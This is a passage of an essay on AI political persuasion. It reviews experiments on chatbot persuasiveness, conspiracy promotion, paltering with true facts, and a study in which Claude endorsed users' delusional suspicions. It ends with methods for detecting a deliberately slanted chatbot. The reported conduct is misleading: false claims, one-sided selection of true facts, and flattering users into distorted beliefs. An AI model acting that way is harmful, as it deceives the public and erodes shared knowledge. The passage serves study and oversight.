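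An average change of 10 points may describe hardly any of the participants. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate a statement again after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot early in the conversation and then partly changed them back.

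### How large is the effect?

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 9.1 for Grok 3. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed.

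Opinions of famous politicians should be harder to change than opinions on policy, because most people have thought more about Donald Trump than about the average policy issue. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) tested this before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* About six minutes with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). An AI that argued for Trump moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, while the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged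 about ten, according to Brewminate.

Some participants also changed how they said they would vote. Among those who talked to the pro-Harris AI, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points. In Canada, the share who said they would vote for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points among those who talked to an AI that supported him. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

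The comparison with advertisements used results from older experiments on different people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison as part of two experiments with 19,145 people. They counted how many participants supported a policy afterwards, so their figures don't correspond to points on the 0 to 100 scale. One group watched a 30 to 60 second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the conversations raised support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the video. The video's figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study, because a technical fault had blanked the video in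 this one.

The AI in these conversations typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, which takes far longer to read than a one-minute video does to watch. The result therefore shows that a conversation persuades more of the people who start it than an advertisement does, but not that AI is more persuasive per minute. An advertisement can also reach people who would never start the conversation.

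Researchers also disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. In the British experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the gain for GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

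### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were good at persuasion and had money at stake. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. Three of the four experiments were about British policy issues.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
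|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people from a survey site | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but too little to rule out chance.

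The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at the debaters' speed and length. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. With the limits in place, the difference between them was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, and the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. So the AI had probably won by making many more claims, rather than through eloquence or an unusual understanding of people.

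The rules may have exaggerated the gap. Human persuaders couldn't paste in text or type while they waited for a reply, but a real campaigner could send paragraphs written in advance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

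### What does the persuading?

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Telling it to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, although many people fear personalised propaganda most.

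Training made more difference than personal information. The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. For each reply, the AI wrote at least 12 drafts and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Burtell and Woodside had named this kind of training as one of AI's advantages. Since Llama is free to download, a group with little money could use it too.

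Evidence from elections supports the importance of facts, but not consistently. When Lin and colleagues told the pro-Poilievre AI to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on voting intentions fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. The same instruction made no clear difference to voting intentions for his rival Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

Chen and colleagues found that the instruction to provide facts didn't make the AIs more persuasive overall, although they copied its wording from the 2025 British study. The instruction made Claude more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers weren't more persuasive, but those that urged people to act, for instance by signing a petition, were. This is only a correlation, and an AI may suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind.

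The slowed-down AI doesn't settle the question either, because the restriction changed its speed, length and number of claims all at once. But for both humans and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Making more claims seems to make many models more persuasive, though not all.

### Does the AI need to say anything false?

In the 2025 study, an AI with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It scored 19 per cent of the claims at 50 or below out of 100, meaning they were mostly inaccurate.

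The most persuasive methods also tended to produce the least accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average rate.

Two other results, however, suggest that the falsehoods didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one Llama model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. And among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of well-supported ones. If so, most of these falsehoods are unintended deception, a by-product of trying to persuade.

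But the falsehoods didn't make the AI less persuasive either. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants thought the partner had made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A persuader who doesn't care about the truth therefore has little reason to check their claims.

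In the election experiments, the AI made false statements even though it was instructed to be truthful. Models arguing for Trump made more inaccurate statements than models arguing for Harris. Political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that AI persuasion can exploit such imbalances in what models "know". Accuracy wasn't related to persuasive success here either, according to a referee's report in the article's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The advertisement study can't show whether the two are related, because truthfulness wasn't among the ten strategies it rated.

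All these studies concern opinions about policies and candidates, but who fired first in the port city is a question of fact. The closest comparison is with experiments on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. In most versions of the experiment, the AI had permission to lie. A separate check found that 91 per cent of the theories were false.

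| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 40.7% |
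| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was on average about as persuasive when promoting the theories as when debunking them. The truth still had some advantage. With the safeguards removed, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one.

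Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its power to promote the theories by about two-thirds and barely affected its power to debunk them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing true facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64 per cent of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

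So carefully selected true facts can account for much of the persuasion. The researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression. The chatbot's answer to the student about the officers' testimony was an example. A ministry could order its chatbot never to state a falsehood and still mislead many people, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence would find nothing wrong. The results for the other models in the table also support the point about true facts. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini, and it was at least as persuasive.

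A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. When instructed to argue for them, it argued against them in 62.5 per cent of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This shows that a developer can build a model that resists such instructions from its users. That resistance offers less protection against a dishonest owner, who could train it away, as the version of GPT-4o without safeguards suggests.

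These experiments had no control group of people who didn't have a persuasive conversation. The researchers relied instead on earlier work in which people who discussed an unrelated subject hardly changed their beliefs. Relying on that work seems reasonable when the shifts are this large. But everyone began undecided, so the results can't show whether an AI could make someone who is sure of the truth doubt it.

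### How long do the changes last?

A month after the first British experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the American election experiment, about a third remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up found much smaller effects. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the first. The researchers hadn't originally planned the follow-up, and many participants didn't return, but the AI's effect was still larger than the human persuaders' after adjusting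 for these dropouts.

Most of a single conversation's effect on opinion therefore seems to fade within a year. The remaining 1.9 points are some evidence that the other results reflect real changes in belief, because people who were only saying what the researchers seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so for months.

Corrections reduced belief faster than the passage of time did. After ordinary GPT-4o had argued for a theory, participants had a second conversation in which they learned of the deception and read rebuttals of the false claims. Their belief dropped by 15.4 points, to slightly below its level before the first conversation. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49 per cent to 99 after the first conversation, and to 10 after the second. But this correction came immediately and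 included an admission that the AI had misled them. The student in the port city would get no such admission from the ministry's chatbot. She would need to come across the judge's report or an honest rival, perhaps months later, and have some reason to believe it.

### A short warning

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether a warning of a few sentences beforehand could make people harder to persuade. People were told that AI models make honest mistakes but may also have other motives, that someone can instruct the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

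Two experiments included 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, they discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's side, with large differences between topics. A warning reduced the change by 48.1 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Telling people which side the AI would take made no further difference.

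The warning may have worked somewhat better than this. Strong answers tend to become milder when people answer again, and the AI usually argued against people's first answers, so part of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion. A warning wouldn't reduce that part, which means it may have removed more than half of the real persuasion.

Trust in AI in general didn't fall significantly. That is encouraging, because a warning that made people distrust everything an AI says would also make it harder for an AI to correct their mistakes. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) suggests that this danger is real. In that experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

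Orchinik and Rand's paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and it concerns disputed policies, not facts. The paper didn't test whether people still notice the warning after seeing it many times. The warning also depends on someone choosing to display it, and an owner who wants to deceive people has good reason not to.

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and many shifted their views anyway. If awareness reduces persuasion, an AI that hid its purpose might have shifted their views further.

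### Survey conversations and ordinary ones

The participants in these studies had volunteered for online surveys, and most were paid. A referee for Lin and colleagues' article pointed out that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than the average voter. In a real campaign, people are also busier and more cynical.

Attention is probably the most serious limit. The policy conversations in the 2026 British study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. According to both British studies, the long, fact-filled conversations that work best may be the hardest to bring about in ordinary life.

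This limit applies less to a chatbot that people already use. The student starts the conversation herself because she has an essay to write, so nobody has to get her attention. But she may ask one question and read one answer, whereas the AI in these experiments argued a case over several turns. The experiments therefore measure the effect of open advocacy better than that of a subtle slant. The 2026 study cites evidence that ordinary exchanges with chatbots can also shift political views.

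Nearly all the results are based on what people said about themselves. The donations are an exception, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing a vote. What people say in public may also differ from what they privately believe. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. The share who would post in the theory's favour rose by about 9 percentage points after Claude or Grok promoted it, an increase that could be due to chance, and fell by 24 points after the models argued against it.

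Finally, the AI usually had no opponent. In an election, a voter who has talked to one side's chatbot will also hear from the other party, the newspapers and her family, and some of the effects may cancel out. The experiments with corrections come closest to testing this, but in them one side spoke first and the other spoke last. They also don't show what happens when someone consults the same slanted chatbot every week for years. Repetition might keep an effect from fading, which would matter a great deal for what a whole society believes. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions researchers still need to test.

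## Could that add up to control over what a whole society believes?

The experiments show what one conversation can do to one person. A government or company that wanted to settle what a whole country believes about its past would need far more than that. Five conditions would have to hold at the same time:

1. Most people use AI systems that answer questions about politics and history.
2. They rely on those answers for facts, instead of using the systems only for emails or homework.
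3. All the widely used systems push beliefs in the same direction.
4. The changes last, or the systems keep renewing them.
5. People have no independent source to check, or don't consult the ones they have.

Controlling what a society believes means being able to pick a false claim and get most of the population to believe it and keep believing it. Swinging a close election takes much less, so AI could do serious political harm in a country even if nobody comes close to controlling what its people believe.

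### How far the conditions hold today

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026 found that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About a quarter use one every day. Worldwide, ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by early 2026 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026).

Use is uneven, however. Among Americans under 50, 57 per cent use ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of those 50 and over, and roughly three-quarters of those 65 and over never use any chatbot. Most non-users have no plans to start, and 45 per cent of them say a major reason is that they don't trust chatbots to be accurate. A deceptive chatbot would therefore not reach half of Americans, including many of the older people who remember the most history.

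Reliance is harder to measure. Gottfried and colleagues report that 42 per cent of all adults, or 86 per cent of chatbot users, search for information with a chatbot. But that includes searches for recipes and repairs, and only 13 per cent of adults get news from one. Among users, 58 per cent say chatbots help how informed they are, and 10 per cent say they hurt. The researchers didn't ask how often people check an answer somewhere else, which matters most here.

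AI answers also reach people who never open a chatbot. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, so a popular search engine's owner may reach more people with its AI than most chatbot companies do. These readers did not choose to consult an AI and may pay little attention to who wrote the text.

The condition about direction is the furthest from being met. ChatGPT reaches 44 per cent of American adults, Gemini 24, Copilot 17, Meta AI 14, Grok 8 and Claude 6. Elon Musk can change what Grok tells its users, but he doesn't control ChatGPT, which has about five times as many. Several American chatbots share a left-leaning tilt, which shows that systems can lean the same way without any plan. But nobody can steer such a tilt, and it mostly concerns values. To place one chosen falsehood in all these products, someone would need a conspiracy among the companies, a law that bound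 them all, or web pages convincing enough to fool every chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe a less obvious way for the owners of the best systems to gain influence. Even if every campaign could buy the same persuasive AI, its makers could still decide which positions it would argue for. They could have it refuse one side's requests, which wouldn't require it to make any false statements.

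### A rough estimate

If every American adult who searches for information with a chatbot had one conversation in which it argued for the same side of the same issue, average national opinion could shift by about 5.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. This estimate assumes that the conversation moves these adults, who make up 42 per cent of the adult population, by 12.9 points and that nobody else moves (0.42 × 12.9 = 5.4). The 12.9 points is the immediate effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found in the people they later questioned again.

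Most of the assumptions behind this calculation favor the deceiver. It assumes that Americans would respond as British survey volunteers did, spend about 14 minutes on the conversation, and hear nothing from anyone who disagreed. It also assumes that every chatbot they used would take the same side. But it ignores people who pass the chatbot's arguments on to friends, which lowers the estimate.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

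| Scenario | Calculation | Shift in the national average |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation for everyone who searches for information with a chatbot | 0.42 × 12.9 | 5.4 points |
| The same people five to ten months later, with no further conversations | 0.42 × 1.9 | 0.8 points |
| Only people who get news from chatbots | 0.13 × 12.9 | 1.7 points |
| Only ChatGPT takes part | 0.44 × 0.86 × 12.9 | 4.9 points |
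| Only Grok takes part | 0.08 × 0.86 × 12.9 | 0.9 points |
| A third of the conversations argue for the other side, equally well | 0.42 × 12.9 × (2/3 − 1/3) | 1.8 points |
| One conversation a month, each of which restores the effect but adds nothing | 0.42 × 12.9, falling to 40 per cent of that | Between 2.2 and 5.4 points |
| One conversation a month, each of which adds its full effect | 0.42 × 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) | 9.0 points after each conversation, 3.6 before the next |

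The ChatGPT and Grok rows assume that each chatbot's users look for information as often as chatbot users in general. The monthly rows assume that 40 per cent of an effect survives each month, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4o in the first of the British experiments. We can only guess whether repeated conversations restore an effect or add to it. Effects can't keep adding up in full for long in people who are already near the end of the scale.

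None of these results looks like control. If average support for compensating the families in the port city fell from 60 to 55, most people would hold about the same view as before. The effect of one conversation after most of a year, 0.8 points, would be hard to detect in an ordinary opinion poll.

But many people can cross the middle of the scale even when the average shift is modest. Of the people who at first opposed the position that the AI argued for, 48 per cent ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. If 42 per cent of the people in a country who opposed a position had that conversation, about a fifth of all its opponents would change sides (0.42 × 0.48). In an evenly divided country, that is 10 per cent of the population. The true effect would be smaller, because some people would change their answer when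 asked again even without the conversation, and because most of the shift fades. But fading would hardly matter if the conversations took place in the week before a referendum.

A patient deceiver who wants to change what people believe about history has the opposite problem and needs effects that last. Repetition is therefore the most important unknown in the table, and older media provide some evidence on it.

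### Radio, cable television and the uncensored internet

German radio is a useful case because its political content changed twice while its transmitters mostly stayed in place. Until 1929 the stations broadcast music, lectures and local information. The Weimar government then introduced political news that favoured it, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda.

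Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, calculated how strong the radio signal was in each locality and compared election results where people could and couldn't receive it. In 1930, when broadcasts were hostile to the Nazis, the party won 18.2 per cent of the vote, about four points less than the estimated 22.3 per cent it would have won without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of pro-Nazi propaganda on the radio, it won 43.9 per cent, an estimated three points or so more than it would have won without radio.

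Adena and colleagues found that once the Nazis had consolidated power, radio led to more denunciations and deportations of Jews and more anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. But the effect depended on what listeners already thought. It was largest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which the researchers measured partly by whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Where anti-Semitism had historically been low, the propaganda backfired, reducing both deportations and letters.

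That result is evidence that a monopoly on broadcasting is not enough for control. It is also hard to explain if listeners only learned from radio which acts the regime would tolerate, so at least some of them seem to have changed their minds, in one direction or the other. Even the gain of 2.9 points came while the Nazis were arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings.

Fox News is a better comparison for a slanted source among competitors. American cable companies added the conservative channel at different times, often for reasons unrelated to local politics. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns with and without the channel. They found that Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in towns that had it. Those towns had shown no such trend before Fox News existed.

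Only about 35 per cent of households could watch Fox News, so it raised the Republican vote nationally by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or around 200,000 votes. That was probably enough to swing the 2000 election, which was decided by a few hundred votes in Florida. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting anyone who watched in the past week, or 11 to 28 per cent, counting only those who watched for at least half an hour at a time.

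They also found that the effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competition weakens a slanted source. The effect had not shrunk by 2004, even though viewers who had simply been slow to notice the slant should have learned to discount it by then. This suggests that regular exposure can sustain an effect that would fade after one conversation, although people who watch a channel for years may also differ from people who try it once.

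The owner of a news channel has to keep viewers as well as persuade them, and many viewers prefer news that agrees with them. Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news* describes a later study that modelled both persuasion and this preference to estimate how far an owner could change political outcomes by changing a channel's content. A chatbot's owner may have more freedom to slant its answers, because people also use chatbots for other tasks, such as making spreadsheets. They can leave a news channel as soon as its politics annoy them, but they might put up with a chatbot's slanted answer about an election if it does those other tasks well.

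The Chinese evidence concerns the last condition, an independent source. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students 18 months of free access to tools for getting past the government's internet controls. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students with access to visit blocked Western news sites. They paid these students $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of The New York Times, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for avoiding censorship.

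Access alone did almost nothing, because students with the free tools didn't look for politically sensitive news. Those who were also encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid for access once the free tools ran out, according to Lantern. Their knowledge and opinions changed broadly. On a combined ranking of all the students, the median student in this group moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile, Lantern reports. The students became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of its government and more likely to plan to leave, according to the American Economic Association.

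These students passed on little of what they learned to other students. Chen and Yang conclude from a simple model that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained access to the uncensored internet. A censor doesn't need to block every source if most people aren't looking for one. In the port city example, the judge's report could be in a public library and make no difference to a student who never thought to ask for it.

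AI differs from these three media in ways that could help either side. A radio station broadcasts the same words to everyone, so opponents can hear the propaganda and answer it. The broadcasts may also repel listeners who dislike them. A chatbot could give each person a version they are likely to accept, which might avoid the backlash that Adena and colleagues found. So far, though, knowing more about the listener has made AI only slightly more persuasive. A chatbot can also answer objections, and its owner can read them, so a ministry that ran one could learn which parts of its story people doubt.

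But an honest chatbot could also weaken Chinese censorship, which is protected by people's lack of demand for banned information. A student who would never visit a foreign newspaper's website may ask a chatbot for help with an essay and come across a banned fact in the answer. An uncensored chatbot is therefore probably a greater threat to a censor than an uncensored website.

### What happens in real conversations

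Experiments and comparisons with radio can't show how often AI is already distorting beliefs. The best direct evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic and two other institutions, who analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers saw summaries. One model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on several scales. In a test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

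One scale measured "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot or supplying invented information counted as severe. Severe cases made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

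They also found signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, about one in 2,100, that the user had come to hold a distorted belief. Some of these users told Claude that it had opened their eyes, then ended a relationship or prepared a public announcement, and most continued to hold the belief.

Claude rarely invented anything in these conversations. Usually the user arrived with a suspicion and asked whether it was crazy, and Claude emphatically endorsed the suspicion. The user then built on that answer and asked again, and the beliefs often became more elaborate. The most common subject was what another person was thinking, for example whether a colleague was part of a conspiracy or a partner was secretly in love.

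This is a different danger from the one David Sacks describes. A chatbot that agrees with everyone strengthens thousands of conflicting private beliefs, so the errors don't add up to one official version of events. They might still make a society easier to deceive, even with nobody controlling what it believes, because once a chatbot has confirmed each person's suspicions, people will find it harder to agree on what happened in the city square.

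There is some reason to expect the problem to persist. In feedback they chose to give, users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion more often than they approved of the average conversation, so a company that trains its model on such ratings could make the problem worse without meaning to. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

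The low rates are weak evidence about political deception. The researchers could detect a distorted belief only if the user showed it in the same conversation, so they regard their figure as a minimum. Someone who accepts a plausible false account of a massacre and closes the window would not be counted. The judge was also a Claude model, which would be unlikely to detect a political error that it shared with the model it was judging. And Anthropic was studying its own product in a week when it had presumably not instructed Claude to deceive anyone, so the study can't show what would happen if an owner did.

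### The case against the fear

Sceptics think people are much harder to fool than this discussion assumes. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans evolved to be careful about what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe and ask whether the speaker is competent and means them well. On his account, most mass persuasion fails, and propaganda seems to work mainly when it tells people what they were already inclined to think. The German radio study fits this account well.

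Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier applied the argument to AI in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). AI can produce more false content, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals, but they doubted that any of these would matter much. There was already far more misinformation than anyone could read, so its spread depends on how many people want it rather than how much exists. The people who wanted it were already satisfied with crude fakes. They also saw little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes the messages much more persuasive, and the later experiments with chatbots have supported this view.

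The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have produced most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. They concluded that political misinformation is not mainly a technological problem.

Hackenburg and colleagues add, from the study of media in general, that messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A mediocre argument with a huge audience therefore persuades more people than a brilliant one that few people read.

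This case is strong against the fear of fake videos and floods of invented articles, which have to compete for attention. It is weaker against a chatbot, for several reasons:

- People go to a chatbot with a question. The sceptics' point about demand assumes that a false story has to find someone who wants it, but the student in the port city wanted the truth and would have received the false story anyway.
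- The persuaders in older studies were weaker than current AI, which has changed opinions more than even elite debaters could.
- People check claims against what they know, and on an obscure event they may know nothing.
- Careful people rely on sources that have been right before. A chatbot that has been right about tax forms and medicines for a year has earned the kind of trust that Mercier describes, and its owner could then exploit it on one subject.
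- Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from societies with competing media. When people hear from both sides, the failure of one side's propaganda may show the strength of the competition and not the strength of their judgement.

The sceptics' evidence doesn't represent a closed society, but the persuasion experiments are just as unrepresentative of an open one, because most of them gave the AI no opponent. For a country like the United States in 2026, the sceptics are probably right that no one could use chatbots to control what people believe about well-known events. Their argument doesn't extend so easily to obscure events, or to a country where every available source repeats the same story. The sceptics regard low demand as a barrier to misinformation, but in Chen and Yang's experiment it protected the censor.

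### Several chatbots or only one

The same technology could therefore have very different effects under different governments.

| Condition | Open country with several chatbots | State that permits only one |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | People choose whether to use one, and about half of American adults do | The state could build the chatbot into schools, offices and public services |
| Reliance | Someone who distrusts one chatbot can switch to another or stop | Giving it up might mean giving up those services |
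| Direction | Owners disagree, though shared training text can produce a common tilt | One direction on every subject the state cares about |
| Duration | Other sources keep interrupting the message | Pupils and workers could hear the same version for decades |
| Independent checks | Courts, archives, newspapers, foreign websites | Memory, private papers and whatever gets past the censor |

A state could control what a society believes even if people use many different chatbots. Chinese companies compete fiercely with one another, but all of them work under the same censorship rules, so a user who switches from one chatbot to another may get a similar answer about Tiananmen. Having many chatbots to choose from protects people only if the competing owners are free to disagree.

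An open country could also lose some of its protection without any change in the law. If most people got their facts from AI, newspapers and archives would have fewer readers and less money, and chatbots would have fewer independent sources to draw on. One company might also dominate the market. ChatGPT already has a large lead, and it alone accounts for 4.9 of the 5.4 points in the estimate above (many of its users also use its rivals).

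Even in a closed state, control over belief would be incomplete. A chatbot that told people queuing for bread that the shops were well stocked would probably lose their trust, as Nazi radio did in towns where people disliked its message. Rulers often don't need people to believe a story, because frightened people will repeat it in public even if they don't believe it.

The deceiver would have the most power over beliefs about events that people can't check against their own experience. The families of those who died in the square know who fired first, and a chatbot is unlikely to persuade them otherwise. Their grandchildren will know only what others tell them, and if they also learned history from the one permitted chatbot, they may have no reason to ask anyone else.

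## How can political deception be detected, and who should police it?

Independent sources protect people from a deceptive chatbot only if someone consults them, and many users won't. Journalists, researchers or officials have to look for deception on users' behalf, and someone needs enough power over the company to make it stop deceiving people. But anyone with that power might also be able to make the chatbot lie.

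### What each method can find

The cheapest method is to ask many chatbots the same questions in several languages and compare the answers. A newspaper or university can do this without any company's permission, and researchers have used it to measure both Chinese censorship and the slant of American chatbots. It works best when only one owner is dishonest, because that owner's chatbot can be compared with its rivals. It fails if all the chatbots repeat the same falsehood, and a difference between two chatbots doesn't show which one is wrong.

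Rare deception is hard to find by asking a chatbot test questions. Suppose a chatbot misleads people on one political question in a thousand. A tester who chose questions at random would need about 3,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one misleading answer, and would still have to recognise it. Testers can improve their odds by starting with subjects where the chatbot's owner has something to gain from misleading people.

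Published system prompts let outsiders read the operator's instructions, as Grok's users did. But readers can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

A record of changes would cover more, because it would list every edit to the prompt, the training data and the raters' guidelines, along with who made and approved it. If an outside auditor had held such a record in May 2025, xAI couldn't have left unclear who made Grok talk about "white genocide". Records are most useful against an employee who acts alone. An owner who orders a lie can also keep the record private, so outsiders need a right to see it.

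Some methods also require access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The table shows what access each method needs and how well it detects slant that uses only true statements.

| Method | Access needed | Would it catch a slant made only of true statements? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the facts in single answers | A chatbot account | No, because every sentence is true |
| Comparing answers across models and languages | Several accounts | Yes, if testers count which facts each answer includes and the rivals don't share the slant |
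| Asking with and without pressure to lie | An account, or the version for programmers | No, because the model never contradicts what it believes |
| Reading the system prompt | The operator's cooperation | Only if the slant comes from the prompt |
| Reading the record of changes | The company's internal files | Yes, if someone wrote the instruction down |
| Searching training data and raters' guidelines | The data and guidelines | Often, because a one-sided selection is visible there |
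| Examining the model's internal activity | The weights | Perhaps, if the model represents whom it is favouring |

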